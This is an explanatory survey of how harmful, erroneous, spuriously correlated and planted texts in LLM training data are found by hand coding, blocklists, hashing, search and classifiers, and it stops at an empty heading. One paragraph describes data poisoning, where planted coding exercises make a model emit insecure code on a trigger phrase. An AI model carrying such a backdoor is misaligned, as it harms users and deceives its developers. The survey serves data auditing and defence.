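# How problematic training data was found before sparse autoencoders, and how the methods compare

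## What counts as a problem in training data, and how finding it is measured

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous number of examples. Auditing training data means searching those examples for harmful, wrong or misleading text, so that developers can remove it, correct it or at least know it is there. Before anyone tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs), people did this by hand and with word lists, statistical tests and other language models. An SAE is a network trained without labels to represent a model's internal numbers as a few active features out of many.

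The amount of text is an obstacle for all these methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose main training mix holds about six trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of one. One person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 34,000 years to read it all, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

### The texts a model learns from

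Training usually starts with a pretraining corpus, a huge and varied collection of text from which the model learns to predict the next token. *Dolma* (2024) documents an open English corpus of three trillion tokens, which *OLMo* (2024) counts in billions of documents. The corpus contains web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedic text, most of it written without language models in mind.

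The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on instruction examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a response to imitate. Another model may write some of these responses. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3's reasoning models, for example, includes synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning. A model trained on such examples can learn the generating model's mistakes.

A preference pair holds two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process behind such a dataset as a product of three distributions. With $x$ for the prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the responses and $y$ for the label, it reads

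$$\Pr(x)\cdot\Pr(r_A,r_B\mid x)\cdot\Pr(y\mid r_A,r_B,x).$$

The formula helps an auditor because a fault can be in any of its three factors. The prompts may be odd, the responses may be bad, or the label may be wrong even though the responses are fine. In the last case, an auditor who reads only the responses will miss the fault.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) treats pretraining, instruction and preference data in separate chapters. This division is useful, though developers blur it. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately include instruction data and reasoning traces in a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, before fine-tuning. They also use prompts for reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a reward replaces the example response.

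### Four kinds of fault

The most familiar problem in training data is harmful content, such as insults, private addresses and instructions for violence. Labels can also be harmful. Movva and colleagues studied votes from LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers, and found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points after controlling for length. Voters often favoured toxic content over a refusal. Training on those votes could teach a model to comply with requests that its developers want it to decline.

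Errors are texts or labels that are wrong. An instruction example might give 54 as the answer to 7 × 8, or a preference label might mark the worse of two proofs as the better one. Such errors can be accidental, caused by a tired annotator or a bug in a script.

A spurious correlation is a link between two properties in the data that a model may learn although nobody intended it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found one in the fine-tuning data of Tulu 3, an open model. Training on maths prompts in a particular format had taught the model to add the phrase "I hope it is correct" to its answers. Each of those texts is harmless on its own. The problem is that the format and the phrase occur together across many examples, which a method that scores documents one at a time has no obvious way to detect.

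Planted examples are training texts that someone inserts to give the model a hidden or harmful behaviour. An attacker might contribute a few hundred ordinary-looking coding exercises in which the answer contains insecure code whenever the prompt contains a certain odd phrase. Unlike other problems in training data, planted examples come from an adversary who has a reason to make them hard to notice.

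These kinds of problem overlap (a planted text can also be an insult), and whether something is a problem at all depends partly on what the developer wants. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF, another collection of human comparisons, shows the opposite preference to LMArena's. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. Neither dataset is corrupt in a technical sense, but a developer who mixes them trains the model on contradictory preferences and has to decide which one is the problem.

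### Known and unknown problems

The choice of method depends more on whether the auditor can name the fault before looking than on what kind of fault it is. A search for private addresses has a known target, so the auditor can write a pattern or a definition and apply it to every document. Anyone can now check for the Tulu 3 phrase in seconds, but it was an unknown problem until someone discovered that it was worth checking for.

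Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish detection from discovery by whether the concept is an input or an output. In detection, the researcher supplies the concept and asks, for example, whether a text mentions dogs. In discovery, the researcher asks a question whose answer is a concept, such as which properties of a headline predict that people will click on it. The concept is "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have specified it in advance as the answer to that question. It may still be a familiar idea, such as "surprise".

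Peng and colleagues use the distinction to defend SAEs, which have lost to simpler methods in large tests of detection but which they consider especially strong at discovery. Their paper is a position paper, and two of its authors, Movva and Emma Pierson, also built the SAE method for preference data described above, so the claim about SAEs needs separate evidence, which later sections weigh. The distinction doesn't depend on that claim. The underlying point, which Movva and colleagues make about older work on preferences, is that researchers who list the features to measure, such as politeness or humour, can find only what is on the list.

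Some problems are only partly known. For example, an auditor may know that the data could contain planted examples but not know what the trigger looks like. Once an auditor discovers an unknown problem, they can define it, build a detector and count its instances, so a full audit often needs a discovery method followed by a detection method.

Discovery commonly relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used embeddings of 1,536 numbers, one embedding for each abstract of a scientific paper. The similarity between lists is easy to compute, so a program can group a million texts without anyone naming the groups first. But a single number in the list usually has no meaning a person could state,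 so the auditor sees that two texts are close and has to work out why.

### Prevalence, precision and recall

Prevalence is the share of texts in a dataset that have a given property. Recall is the share of faulty texts that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean texts that a method flags. People often confuse a low false-alarm rate with high precision, but when faults are rare, a method with a low false-alarm rate can still have low precision.

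Take 1,000,000 documents of which 100 are harmful, a prevalence of one in 10,000. A detector with 95% recall finds 95 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean documents, which is 9,999. The auditor receives 10,094 flagged documents, of which 95 are harmful, so precision is 0.94%. In general, for prevalence $p$, recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}.$$

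Nothing about the detector has to change for this number to move enormously:

| Harmful documents per million | Correctly flagged | Flagged by mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

If half the texts in a test set are harmful, the same detector will have a precision of 99%. That figure is correct for the test set but nearly useless for predicting the detector's precision on a corpus where harm is rare. A reader therefore has good reason to ask how common harmful texts were in the test set behind any precision figure.

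To reach 50% precision when one document in 10,000 is harmful, the detector would have to raise fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 clean documents. It is easier to run a second detector on only the flagged texts. If the second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, both would flag about 90 harmful and 100 clean documents, for a precision of 47%. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be fully independent, though, because a news report that quotes a slur is likely to fool both.

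How much low precision matters depends on what happens to the flagged texts. A developer who deletes all 10,094 loses about 1% of the corpus, which may be acceptable in pretraining. A human reviewer also benefits, because one in every 106 flagged texts is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole corpus, but the reviewer still has to read ten thousand documents.

The measure is least reliable when an auditor uses the raw count of flags to estimate prevalence. The detector flags 1.01% of the corpus, but the true prevalence is 0.01%, so the estimate is about a hundred times too high. If $q$ is the flagged share, the corrected estimate is $p=(q-f)/(r-f)$, which gives the correct 100 per million when the exact values are used. But if the auditor believes the false-alarm rate $f$ is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula gives about 1,160 per million. Ten false alarms in a trial of 1,000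 clean documents would be consistent with a rate anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, so the correction is useless at this prevalence without a far larger trial.

Recall is even harder to measure, because it requires knowing which faults the method missed. An auditor can estimate it for a known problem by labeling a sample and checking what share of the faulty texts the detector catches. There is no complete list of faults to compare against when the problem is unknown, so researchers tend to plant faults themselves. Jiang and colleagues mixed 10 texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, into 990 ordinary ones, then checked which methods recovered the pattern. The right answer in such a test is known, but the prevalence is 1%, a hundred times that of the example above, and the test includes only faults the researchers thought of.

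### How much reading a rare fault takes

The alternative to a detector is to draw documents at random and read them. Random reading has one large advantage, which is that the reader can notice things nobody asked about. Its weakness is arithmetic. If a fault has prevalence $p$, the chance of missing it in $n$ random documents is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one case, that quantity must fall to 0.05:

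$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

If one document in 10,000 has the problem, a reader needs to sample about 30,000 documents for a good chance of seeing at least one case. At a minute each, that takes 500 hours. A reader who stops at 1,000 documents has less than a 10% chance of seeing any. The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 30,000 documents are enough for a corpus of a million or a billion.

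Statisticians use the same relation in reverse, as the rule of three. If a sample of $n$ contains no cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and recommends it for judging how strongly a lack of cases in a large dataset suggests that none exist. An auditor who reads 3,000 documents and finds nothing can say that the fault probably affects fewer than one in 1,000, which could still mean almost a million bad documents in a corpus of a billion.

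Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the reader recognises a fault on sight. That is mostly fair for insults, but a single example of a spurious correlation looks normal, and a reader might need to see five before suspecting a pattern. If one document in 10,000 contains an example, the reader would have to get through about 91,500 documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least five, and would have to remember the first when the fifth came up.

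### What "before sparse autoencoders" means

SAEs are older than today's language models, and early work trained them on images. Their use on language models dates from 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied them to two small models that September in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a detailed study of a one-layer model, on 4 October. The 2023 date is mostly a convention, since Cunningham and colleagues cite closely related work on language models from 2021.

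The goal of both papers was to understand models. Within a year, researchers began using SAEs to study collections of text. In August 2024, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts to improve search. The work on votes and on Tulu 3, which uses SAEs to find faults in training data, reached conferences in 2026.

"Before" therefore refers to when these methods originated, since they are still used and new versions are still being developed. In 2025, Ettinger and colleagues built new tools to remove duplicates across trillions of tokens, using the older approach of scanning the whole corpus. SAE audits also draw on older methods. Movva and colleagues named their method after What's In My Big Data, an earlier tool for exploring pretraining corpora. To check that each feature's description fits, they have a language model label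 sample pairs, much as an annotator applies a written category to a text.

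## Coding a sample by hand

Social scientists use content analysis to describe collections of texts too large to read in full. In a process called coding, people read a sample and give each text one or more labels from a fixed set. These coders follow a codebook that defines the labels and gives rules for borderline cases. The method works on training data much as it does on newspapers.

### Drawing the sample and writing the codebook

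To estimate how common a fault is, an auditor has to draw the sample at random. Drawing at random within groups also lets the auditor compare them. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), researchers drew 50 documents from each of four groups of web crawls in each of 22 languages. They found that newer crawls from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, yielded unnatural text about half as often as the other three groups. For *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), two judges labelled 491 web pages that the researchers had hand-picked to represent every harm in their scheme. That set can be used to test a detector, but not to estimate how much of the web is harmful.

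Someone then reads part of the sample without any categories in mind. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, did this with the "harmless" half of HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers had created that data by trying to provoke a model and then comparing two of its responses for harm. The researchers read 400 conversations, looking only at the preferred responses, and found the same types repeatedly. Some responses declined the request or explained why it was harmful. Others were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or printing symbols. The rest were harmful, and the crowdworkers had preferred them because the other response was worse.

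Those types became the codebook. The researchers applied it to 4,200 random conversations and found that 11.8% of the preferred responses were acceptable, 44.5% unhelpful and 43.7% harmful. With a sample that large, the sampling error on the first figure is only about one percentage point either way. But the coders were the paper's authors, so we can't tell from the figures whether other coders would apply the categories in the same way.

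The auditor trains coders who didn't write the codebook. For *MOMENTA* (2021), a study of harmful memes, coders read the guidelines and then took part in discussion sessions to check that they could tell harmful content from satire. After training, at least two coders label the same texts without seeing each other's labels. This is called double-coding, and it lets the auditor measure how much the coders agree.

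### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders each label the same 100 texts:

| | Coder B: harmful | Coder B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: harmful** | 8 | 5 |
| **Coder A: harmless** | 5 | 82 |

They agree on 90 texts, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.90. That sounds high, but most texts are harmless, and two people who called nearly everything harmless without reading it would agree most of the time too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each coder used "harmful" for 13 texts and "harmless" for 87. If they had handed out those labels independently of the content, the agreement to expect would be

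$$p_e = 0.13\times0.13+0.87\times0.87 = 0.774.$$

Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually filled:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.774}{1-0.774}\approx 0.56.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The 0.56 reflects weak agreement about which texts were harmful. In the table, at least one coder called 18 texts harmful, and the coders agreed on only 8 of those.

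Kappa depends on how common the category is. If the coders had agreed on 45 harmful and 45 harmless texts and disagreed on the other ten, five in each direction, agreement would still be 0.90 but kappa would be 0.80. If they had instead agreed on one harmful and 89 harmless texts, kappa would be 0.11. An auditor of rare faults should therefore expect low kappas and publish the whole table, because either careless coding or a rare category can produce a low kappa.

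Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more situations. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares exactly two coders. Alpha allows any number, and it tolerates gaps where a coder skipped a text. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others. In *MOMENTA*, two coders would often call a meme "partially harmful" while the third chose "very harmful", and a sensible measure should penalise that less than a split between "very harmful" and "harmless". Alpha also pools all the coders' labels to work out chance disagreement, where kappa uses each coder's own habits. In the example both coders flag equally often, so the two measures nearly coincide (0.560 for alpha, 0.558 for kappa).

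Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. The example fails by that convention. It would count as "moderate" on Landis and Koch's older scale for kappa, but they based their cut-offs on personal opinion.

### From labels to a prevalence

The coders can discuss the ten disputed texts and agree on labels, or a third person can decide. The discussion is often more useful than the resulting labels, because a dispute may show that the codebook has no rule for a case such as a news report that quotes a slur. The judges in *Towards Safer Pretraining* used their disagreements to refine the guidelines. An auditor who changes the codebook should then measure agreement again on new texts, because coders who have discussed a text can no longer label it independently.

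If the coders agree that 12 of 100 texts are harmful, the estimated prevalence is 12%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 20%. One way to calculate such an interval is to invert the binomial test, keeping every prevalence that would not make the observed count surprising. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) used this method for a later release of the same multilingual web data, after speakers of 23 languages had read between 50 and 1,000 documents each.

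The interval accounts only for sampling error. Depending on how the coders resolve the ten disputes, the count could be anywhere from 8 to 18, a range nearly as wide as the interval. Coding 1,000 texts would shrink the interval to roughly 10% to 14%, but if the coders still disagreed on one text in ten, the range from disputes would stay as wide as before. Improving the codebook would then reduce the uncertainty more than enlarging the sample further.

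### An audit of 205 web corpora

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) hand-coded samples from five public collections of web text, on a scale that few audits have matched. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix pair sentences with their translations, while OSCAR and mC4 hold separate text for each language. The researchers treated each language's portion of a collection as a separate corpus and drew 100 random lines from it, or fewer if the corpus was smaller. Fifty-one volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages well, coded the lines, with one coder per line.

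The codebook had three codes for correct lines: natural text, a single word or short phrase, and boilerplate such as "Reference number: 13634". Three error codes covered wrong translations, the wrong language, and material that isn't language. Coders also flagged offensive and pornographic lines.

| Collection | Languages sampled | Correct lines, each language counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by size | Samples with no correct line | Samples under half correct |
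|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 7 | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 0 | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 1 | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 7 | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 0 | 9 |

Of the 205 samples, 15 contained no correct line and 87 were less than half correct. CCAligned's Silesian corpus consists of 12 lines, 11 of which aren't language. A larger corpus can contain correct lines even if its sample has none. None of the 100 lines sampled from CCAligned's Telugu in Latin script was correct, but the rule of three still allows for up to about 750 correct lines among the corpus's 25,272.

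The two averages explain why nobody had reported the problem. English makes up 43% of OSCAR's sentences, so a reader who sampled the whole collection at random would see a lot of good English and conclude that the data was fine. The researchers deliberately chose the smallest languages, so 87 out of 205 is not an estimate for all the corpora in these collections.

The researchers wanted an upper bound on quality, so they told coders to forgive mistakes when the overall meaning came through, and they counted boilerplate as correct. Coders marked 35% of CCAligned's Yoruba sample as correct, but only 6% of the sample was natural sentences. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the same codes to corpora of Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, but counted boilerplate as unusable. Their sample from the CulturaX collection contained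 no errors, but 93% of it was boilerplate, mostly machine-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and stations. They therefore counted only 7% of the sample as usable, though all of it would have been correct under the earlier rule.

Their audit also suggests that the problem persisted after the 2021 findings. One native speaker coded 100 examples from each corpus and found that 99% of the sample was noise in NLLB, which lists 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs. In HPLT 3.0, only 12% of the Lombard sample was correct, and much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh. *HPLT 3.0* had reported little misidentified text in most of the languages its inspectors read, so a good result in one language is weak evidence about another.

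Coders don't always need to know the language. Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers repeat some of the work with dictionaries and web searches. On CCAligned, they matched the proficient coders' labels 66% of the time with all six codes, and 79% when they only had to separate correct from incorrect. On OSCAR, which has no translations to judge, they reached 98% with the full set of codes. Some errors came from the codebook, since coders understood "short" and "boilerplate" differently and had no code for text that was correct but unnatural.

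### Why coders disagree about harm

A better-informed coder could settle whether a line is in Yoruba, but well-informed people can read the same post carefully and still disagree about whether it is harmful. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their own beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English without being vulgar or racist, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone.

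Ratings of the anti-Black posts varied with the raters' attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found those posts (a correlation of −0.57). People who thought hate speech does real harm rated them as more racist (0.53). More traditional raters found vulgar posts more offensive, though this correlation was weaker (0.25). Black raters found the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than white raters did, and the two groups didn't differ in their ratings of the posts in African American English.

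Fifteen hand-picked posts are a small sample, so the researchers also had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post, as in an ordinary labelling project. The links between raters' beliefs and their ratings of anti-Black posts were in the same direction, but the statistical evidence was weaker. In this set, conservative raters also found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. Two auditors who each hire three coders may therefore find different rates of harm in the same data, even if all the coders are careful.

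One remedy is to make the codebook detailed enough to leave little room for personal views. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this the prescriptive approach in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They tested it by having three groups of 20 people label 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for many coders, was 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines, 0.20 in the group that judged by their own feelings, and 0.15 in the group with only a short definition. A short definition alone apparently does little to improve agreement.

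High agreement shows that coders apply the same rule, but the rule itself may be bad. Sap and colleagues point out that some datasets with detailed definitions of toxicity are still biased against African American English. Writing the rule down at least lets critics object to it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) goes further by having coders record which guideline they applied to each text, a record most projects don't keep.

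The other response, the descriptive approach, is to keep the disagreement as data. A post that four of six people call harmful keeps the label "four of six", and a model can learn to predict the split. Majority voting would discard the labels of the two dissenters, who may be the people the post is about. But Röttger and colleagues note that capturing a representative range of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of coders per text, and that without a correct answer to check against, a difference of belief can't be told apart from a mistake.

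The codebook is the better choice for an audit that ends in deleting or keeping texts, because the developer needs a cutoff and should be able to state it. Storing each coder's original label alongside the final one takes almost no extra work, though, and shows which deletions people would dispute.

### What hand coding finds and misses

People reading a sample notice faults that nobody told them to look for. Kreutzer and colleagues found that much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4 is Twi, a language of Ghana. They also found sentence pairs that looked like translations but stated different facts, such as an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK paired with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. In HH-RLHF, Chehbouni and colleagues found supposedly provocative prompts that were as mild as a question about alphabet soup.

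Researchers also judge automatic methods against hand-coded samples. Kreutzer and colleagues used their labels to test whether language-identification software could clean up CCAligned. In corpora that were less than half correct, the better of two programs raised median precision from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. Without the hand labels, a developer would have seen a smaller, apparently cleaner corpus and not known how much correct text had been lost.

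Samples of this size usually miss rare faults. Reading more takes time, and how much depends on the material: 100 clean English lines took a native speaker under two minutes, while 100 lines in an unfamiliar language could take two hours. Having two people code the same sample doubles the work. The results also go out of date when a new version of the corpus is released, which is why *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), on Slovak web text, proposes turning speakers' judgements into checks that run on every build.

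Coding harmful text by hand can also hurt the coders. Sap and colleagues note that content moderation can cause moderators significant psychological harm, and coders read the same kind of material. Screening the corpus first saves coders time on clean documents but makes this problem worse, because a larger share of what they read is abuse. Language models can be prompted to label much of the text instead, but people still have to read some of it to check the labels.

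## Scanning a whole corpus for known problems

A program can check every document in a corpus, so it can find faults too rare to turn up in any sample that people have time to read. But someone first has to describe the fault in a form the program can use, such as a list of words, a search query, a set of labelled examples or a written instruction to a language model. Each of these forms fails in different ways.

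### Word lists

The simplest scan needs only a corpus and a blocklist, a list of banned words. A program splits each document into words, compares them with the list, and deletes or marks any document that has a match.

Researchers have closely studied the effects in C4, a corpus of English web pages used to train early models such as T5. Its creators took the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, dropped short and malformed pages, then removed every page containing a word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

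*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the number of documents from 395 million to 365 million, or about 8%, but removed 42 of the 198 billion tokens, or 21%, so a removed document was on average more than three times as long as one that stayed. We'd expect this from a rule that deletes a document for a single match, since a long document has more chances to contain a banned word.

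To find out what the removed documents were about, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort a random sample of 100,000 into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% may have been rightly removed, because a page about politics can also be hateful, but a large share of the deletions clearly had little to do with pornography.

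The blocklist also removed documents in some English dialects far more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets. The list removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. These rates are rough because a model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages. African American English made up only about 0.11% of documents before the blocklist was applied and 0.07% after, calculated from the published figures.

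Documents mentioning sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those mentioning race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The blocklist correctly removed most of this sample, but its mistakes included pages about same-sex marriage. The researchers recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora at all.

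A blocklist also misses anything its compilers didn't think of. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) scanned C4 with a different list of offensive terms. It found only 47 uses of terms unrelated to identity, which suggests the original list had covered those well, but 158,000 uses of possibly offensive terms for minorities. Word lists also can't catch insults made entirely of ordinary words.

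Some developers apply the same idea to web addresses, so that they can discard a page before processing its text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that combines a list of 4.6 million blocked domains with a score for suspicious words in the address, giving more weight to more severe words. Developers disagree about what to do with a match. UT1, a public list of websites by category, labels 3.5 million domains as adult. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, uses UT1 only to label pages, mainly because of the list's false positives. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus whose developers added more sites to UT1's and removed all of them. They accepted losing many harmless websites in order to catch more harmful ones.

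### Counting and searching

Deleting whole documents on a match is a crude use of a scan. An auditor can learn much more by counting the matches and looking at them in context. Elazar and colleagues built tools for both and used them on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes of text.

Their search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. To find the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tulu 3 had picked up from its maths data, a search engine looks up those five words, keeps the documents listed under all of them, and checks that the words stand next to each other. Building the index requires reading the whole corpus once, but queries are fast after that because the engine doesn't reread the text.

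To count, the program divides the corpus among many processors, has each one count its share, and adds up the results. This becomes difficult when there are too many different things to count. Finding duplicates in C4 by keeping every document in memory, for example, would take over 800 gigabytes. Elazar and colleagues instead computed a hash of each document, a short code that is always the same for identical texts and almost never the same for different ones, and counted documents with the same hash as duplicates.

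About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model, had at least one exact copy in the same corpus. In OSCAR, one message asking visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times. The share of documents that have copies overstates how much a developer would delete, because one document from each group of copies would be kept. In the Pile, a corpus of 211 million documents from 22 sources, 139 million documents (66%) fall into 64.6 million groups of identical texts. Keeping one from each group would mean deleting about 74 million documents, or 35% of the corpus. The Pile's makers also created many of these copies intentionally, by repeating the sources they considered best.

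Hashing can't match two texts that differ by even one character. C4 has no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues found clusters of pages that came from the same template, such as thousands of phone directory entries that differ only in the number. They noticed these by plotting the number of documents of each length, where a template produces a spike. In the Pile, nearly 1% of documents are exactly 8,194 characters long because of the way its makers cut up a set of maths problems. A simple count can reveal a problem nobody had identified, as long as someone looks at the plot and reads the documents behind the spike.

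To find personal data, the researchers wrote regular expressions, which are patterns of characters such as three digits, three digits and then four digits. They then read up to 100 matches of each type from each corpus to see how many were real. The same pattern for phone numbers gave very different results:

| Corpus | Matches | Share of checked matches that were real | Estimated phone numbers |
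|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 75 million | 94% | 70 million |
| mC4 (English) | 6.2 billion | 66% | 4.1 billion |
| The Stack (code) | 505 million | 9% | 45 million |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 15 million | 7% | 1 million |

Code and captions contain many ten-digit numbers that aren't phone numbers, such as timestamps and product codes. Software version numbers can look like IP addresses. An auditor who tested the phone number pattern on RedPajama and assumed it was equally precise on The Stack would overestimate the number of phone numbers there more than tenfold. Even the corrected figure is rough, because nine real matches out of 100 are consistent with 21 to 83 million phone numbers in The Stack. Elazar and colleagues couldn't estimate recall, and their patterns can't find names or home addresses, which have no standard format.

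An index can also show whether a corpus contains the questions that researchers use to test the model. If it does, the model may repeat an answer from its training data instead of working it out, and its test score will be too high. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 test sets. For 67 of these, fewer than 5% of the questions appeared in any of the corpora. But RedPajama contained all the test questions from COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and 67% of those from RTE, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

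These figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. Each item in the QNLI test pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the sentences alone and found 53.6% of them. Elazar and colleagues required the sentence and its question to appear in the same document, and found only about 0.1%. The first figure mostly reflects the Wikipedia text in C4, so the second is better evidence of whether the test itself leaked, though that search would miss reworded copies.

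### Trained classifiers

A classifier can pick up on combinations of words that nobody listed. Developers collect texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless and train the classifier to predict the labels. It gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the auditor flags texts that score above a chosen threshold.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used this method on two collections of about eight million web pages each, all of which Reddit users had linked to. One was WebText, which OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, and the other was OpenWebText, a public imitation. They scored every document with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. It estimates how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. With a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 2.1% of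 OpenWebText (roughly 170,000 documents) and 4.3% of WebText (roughly 340,000). The rate was higher in WebText even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities.

The researchers also looked up where people had shared the links. At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3%, were shared in communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined, and GPT-2 had trained on at least 40,000 documents shared in one quarantined forum, r/The_Donald. Checking where a document was shared doesn't depend on its wording, so it can find politely worded propaganda that a toxicity classifier would miss. It can also flag an ordinary news article because someone shared it on a hateful forum.

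To check the classifier, three of the researchers judged 100 documents by hand and agreed with its scores 88% of the time. As with human coders, raw agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when most texts are clean, so we can't infer the classifier's precision on the whole corpus from this figure.

Elazar and colleagues later scanned OpenWebText too, and classified 16.5% of its documents as toxic with a different classifier and 13.8% with a word list. One likely reason for the difference from Gehman and colleagues' result is that Gehman and colleagues scored whole documents, while Elazar and colleagues ran their classifier on each sentence and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was. If a classifier wrongly flags one clean sentence in 200, it will flag about 18% of clean documents that are 40 sentences long. A figure such as "2% of this corpus is toxic" is therefore hard to interpret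 without knowing the classifier, the threshold and the unit of text.

Similar totals can also be misleading, because detectors may be flagging different material. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of pages, an older statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and a list of hateful terms flagged 6.38%. The list mostly caught slurs, the older classifier also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages the neural network flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Each detector found clear hate speech that the others missed, so each one's recall must be well below 100%.

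Their results also show that a general quality filter can't replace a search for hate speech. A common way to judge quality is to train a small language model on Wikipedia and measure how well it predicts each page. The neural network found hate speech about as often in the best third of pages (5.77%) as in the worst (5.66%). The same filter worked much better for pornography. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.08% of the best third and 1.98% of the worst.

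Classifiers share one of the main faults of blocklists, which is that they flag harmless text. Gehman and colleagues cite research, including Sap et al. (2019), that found toxicity detectors overestimate toxicity in African American English, and other work that found the same for harmless mentions of identity such as "I'm a gay man". This happens partly because detectors rely too much on individual words and partly because of how their training data is labelled. If labellers mark a dialect as rude, the classifier learns to treat that dialect's vocabulary as a sign of toxicity. It then applies that association to every document in the corpus.

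Classifiers are still better than rules in most respects. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) cites several comparisons in which the Perspective classifier was far more accurate than rule-based systems. A classifier's strictness is also easy to adjust.

### Choosing a threshold

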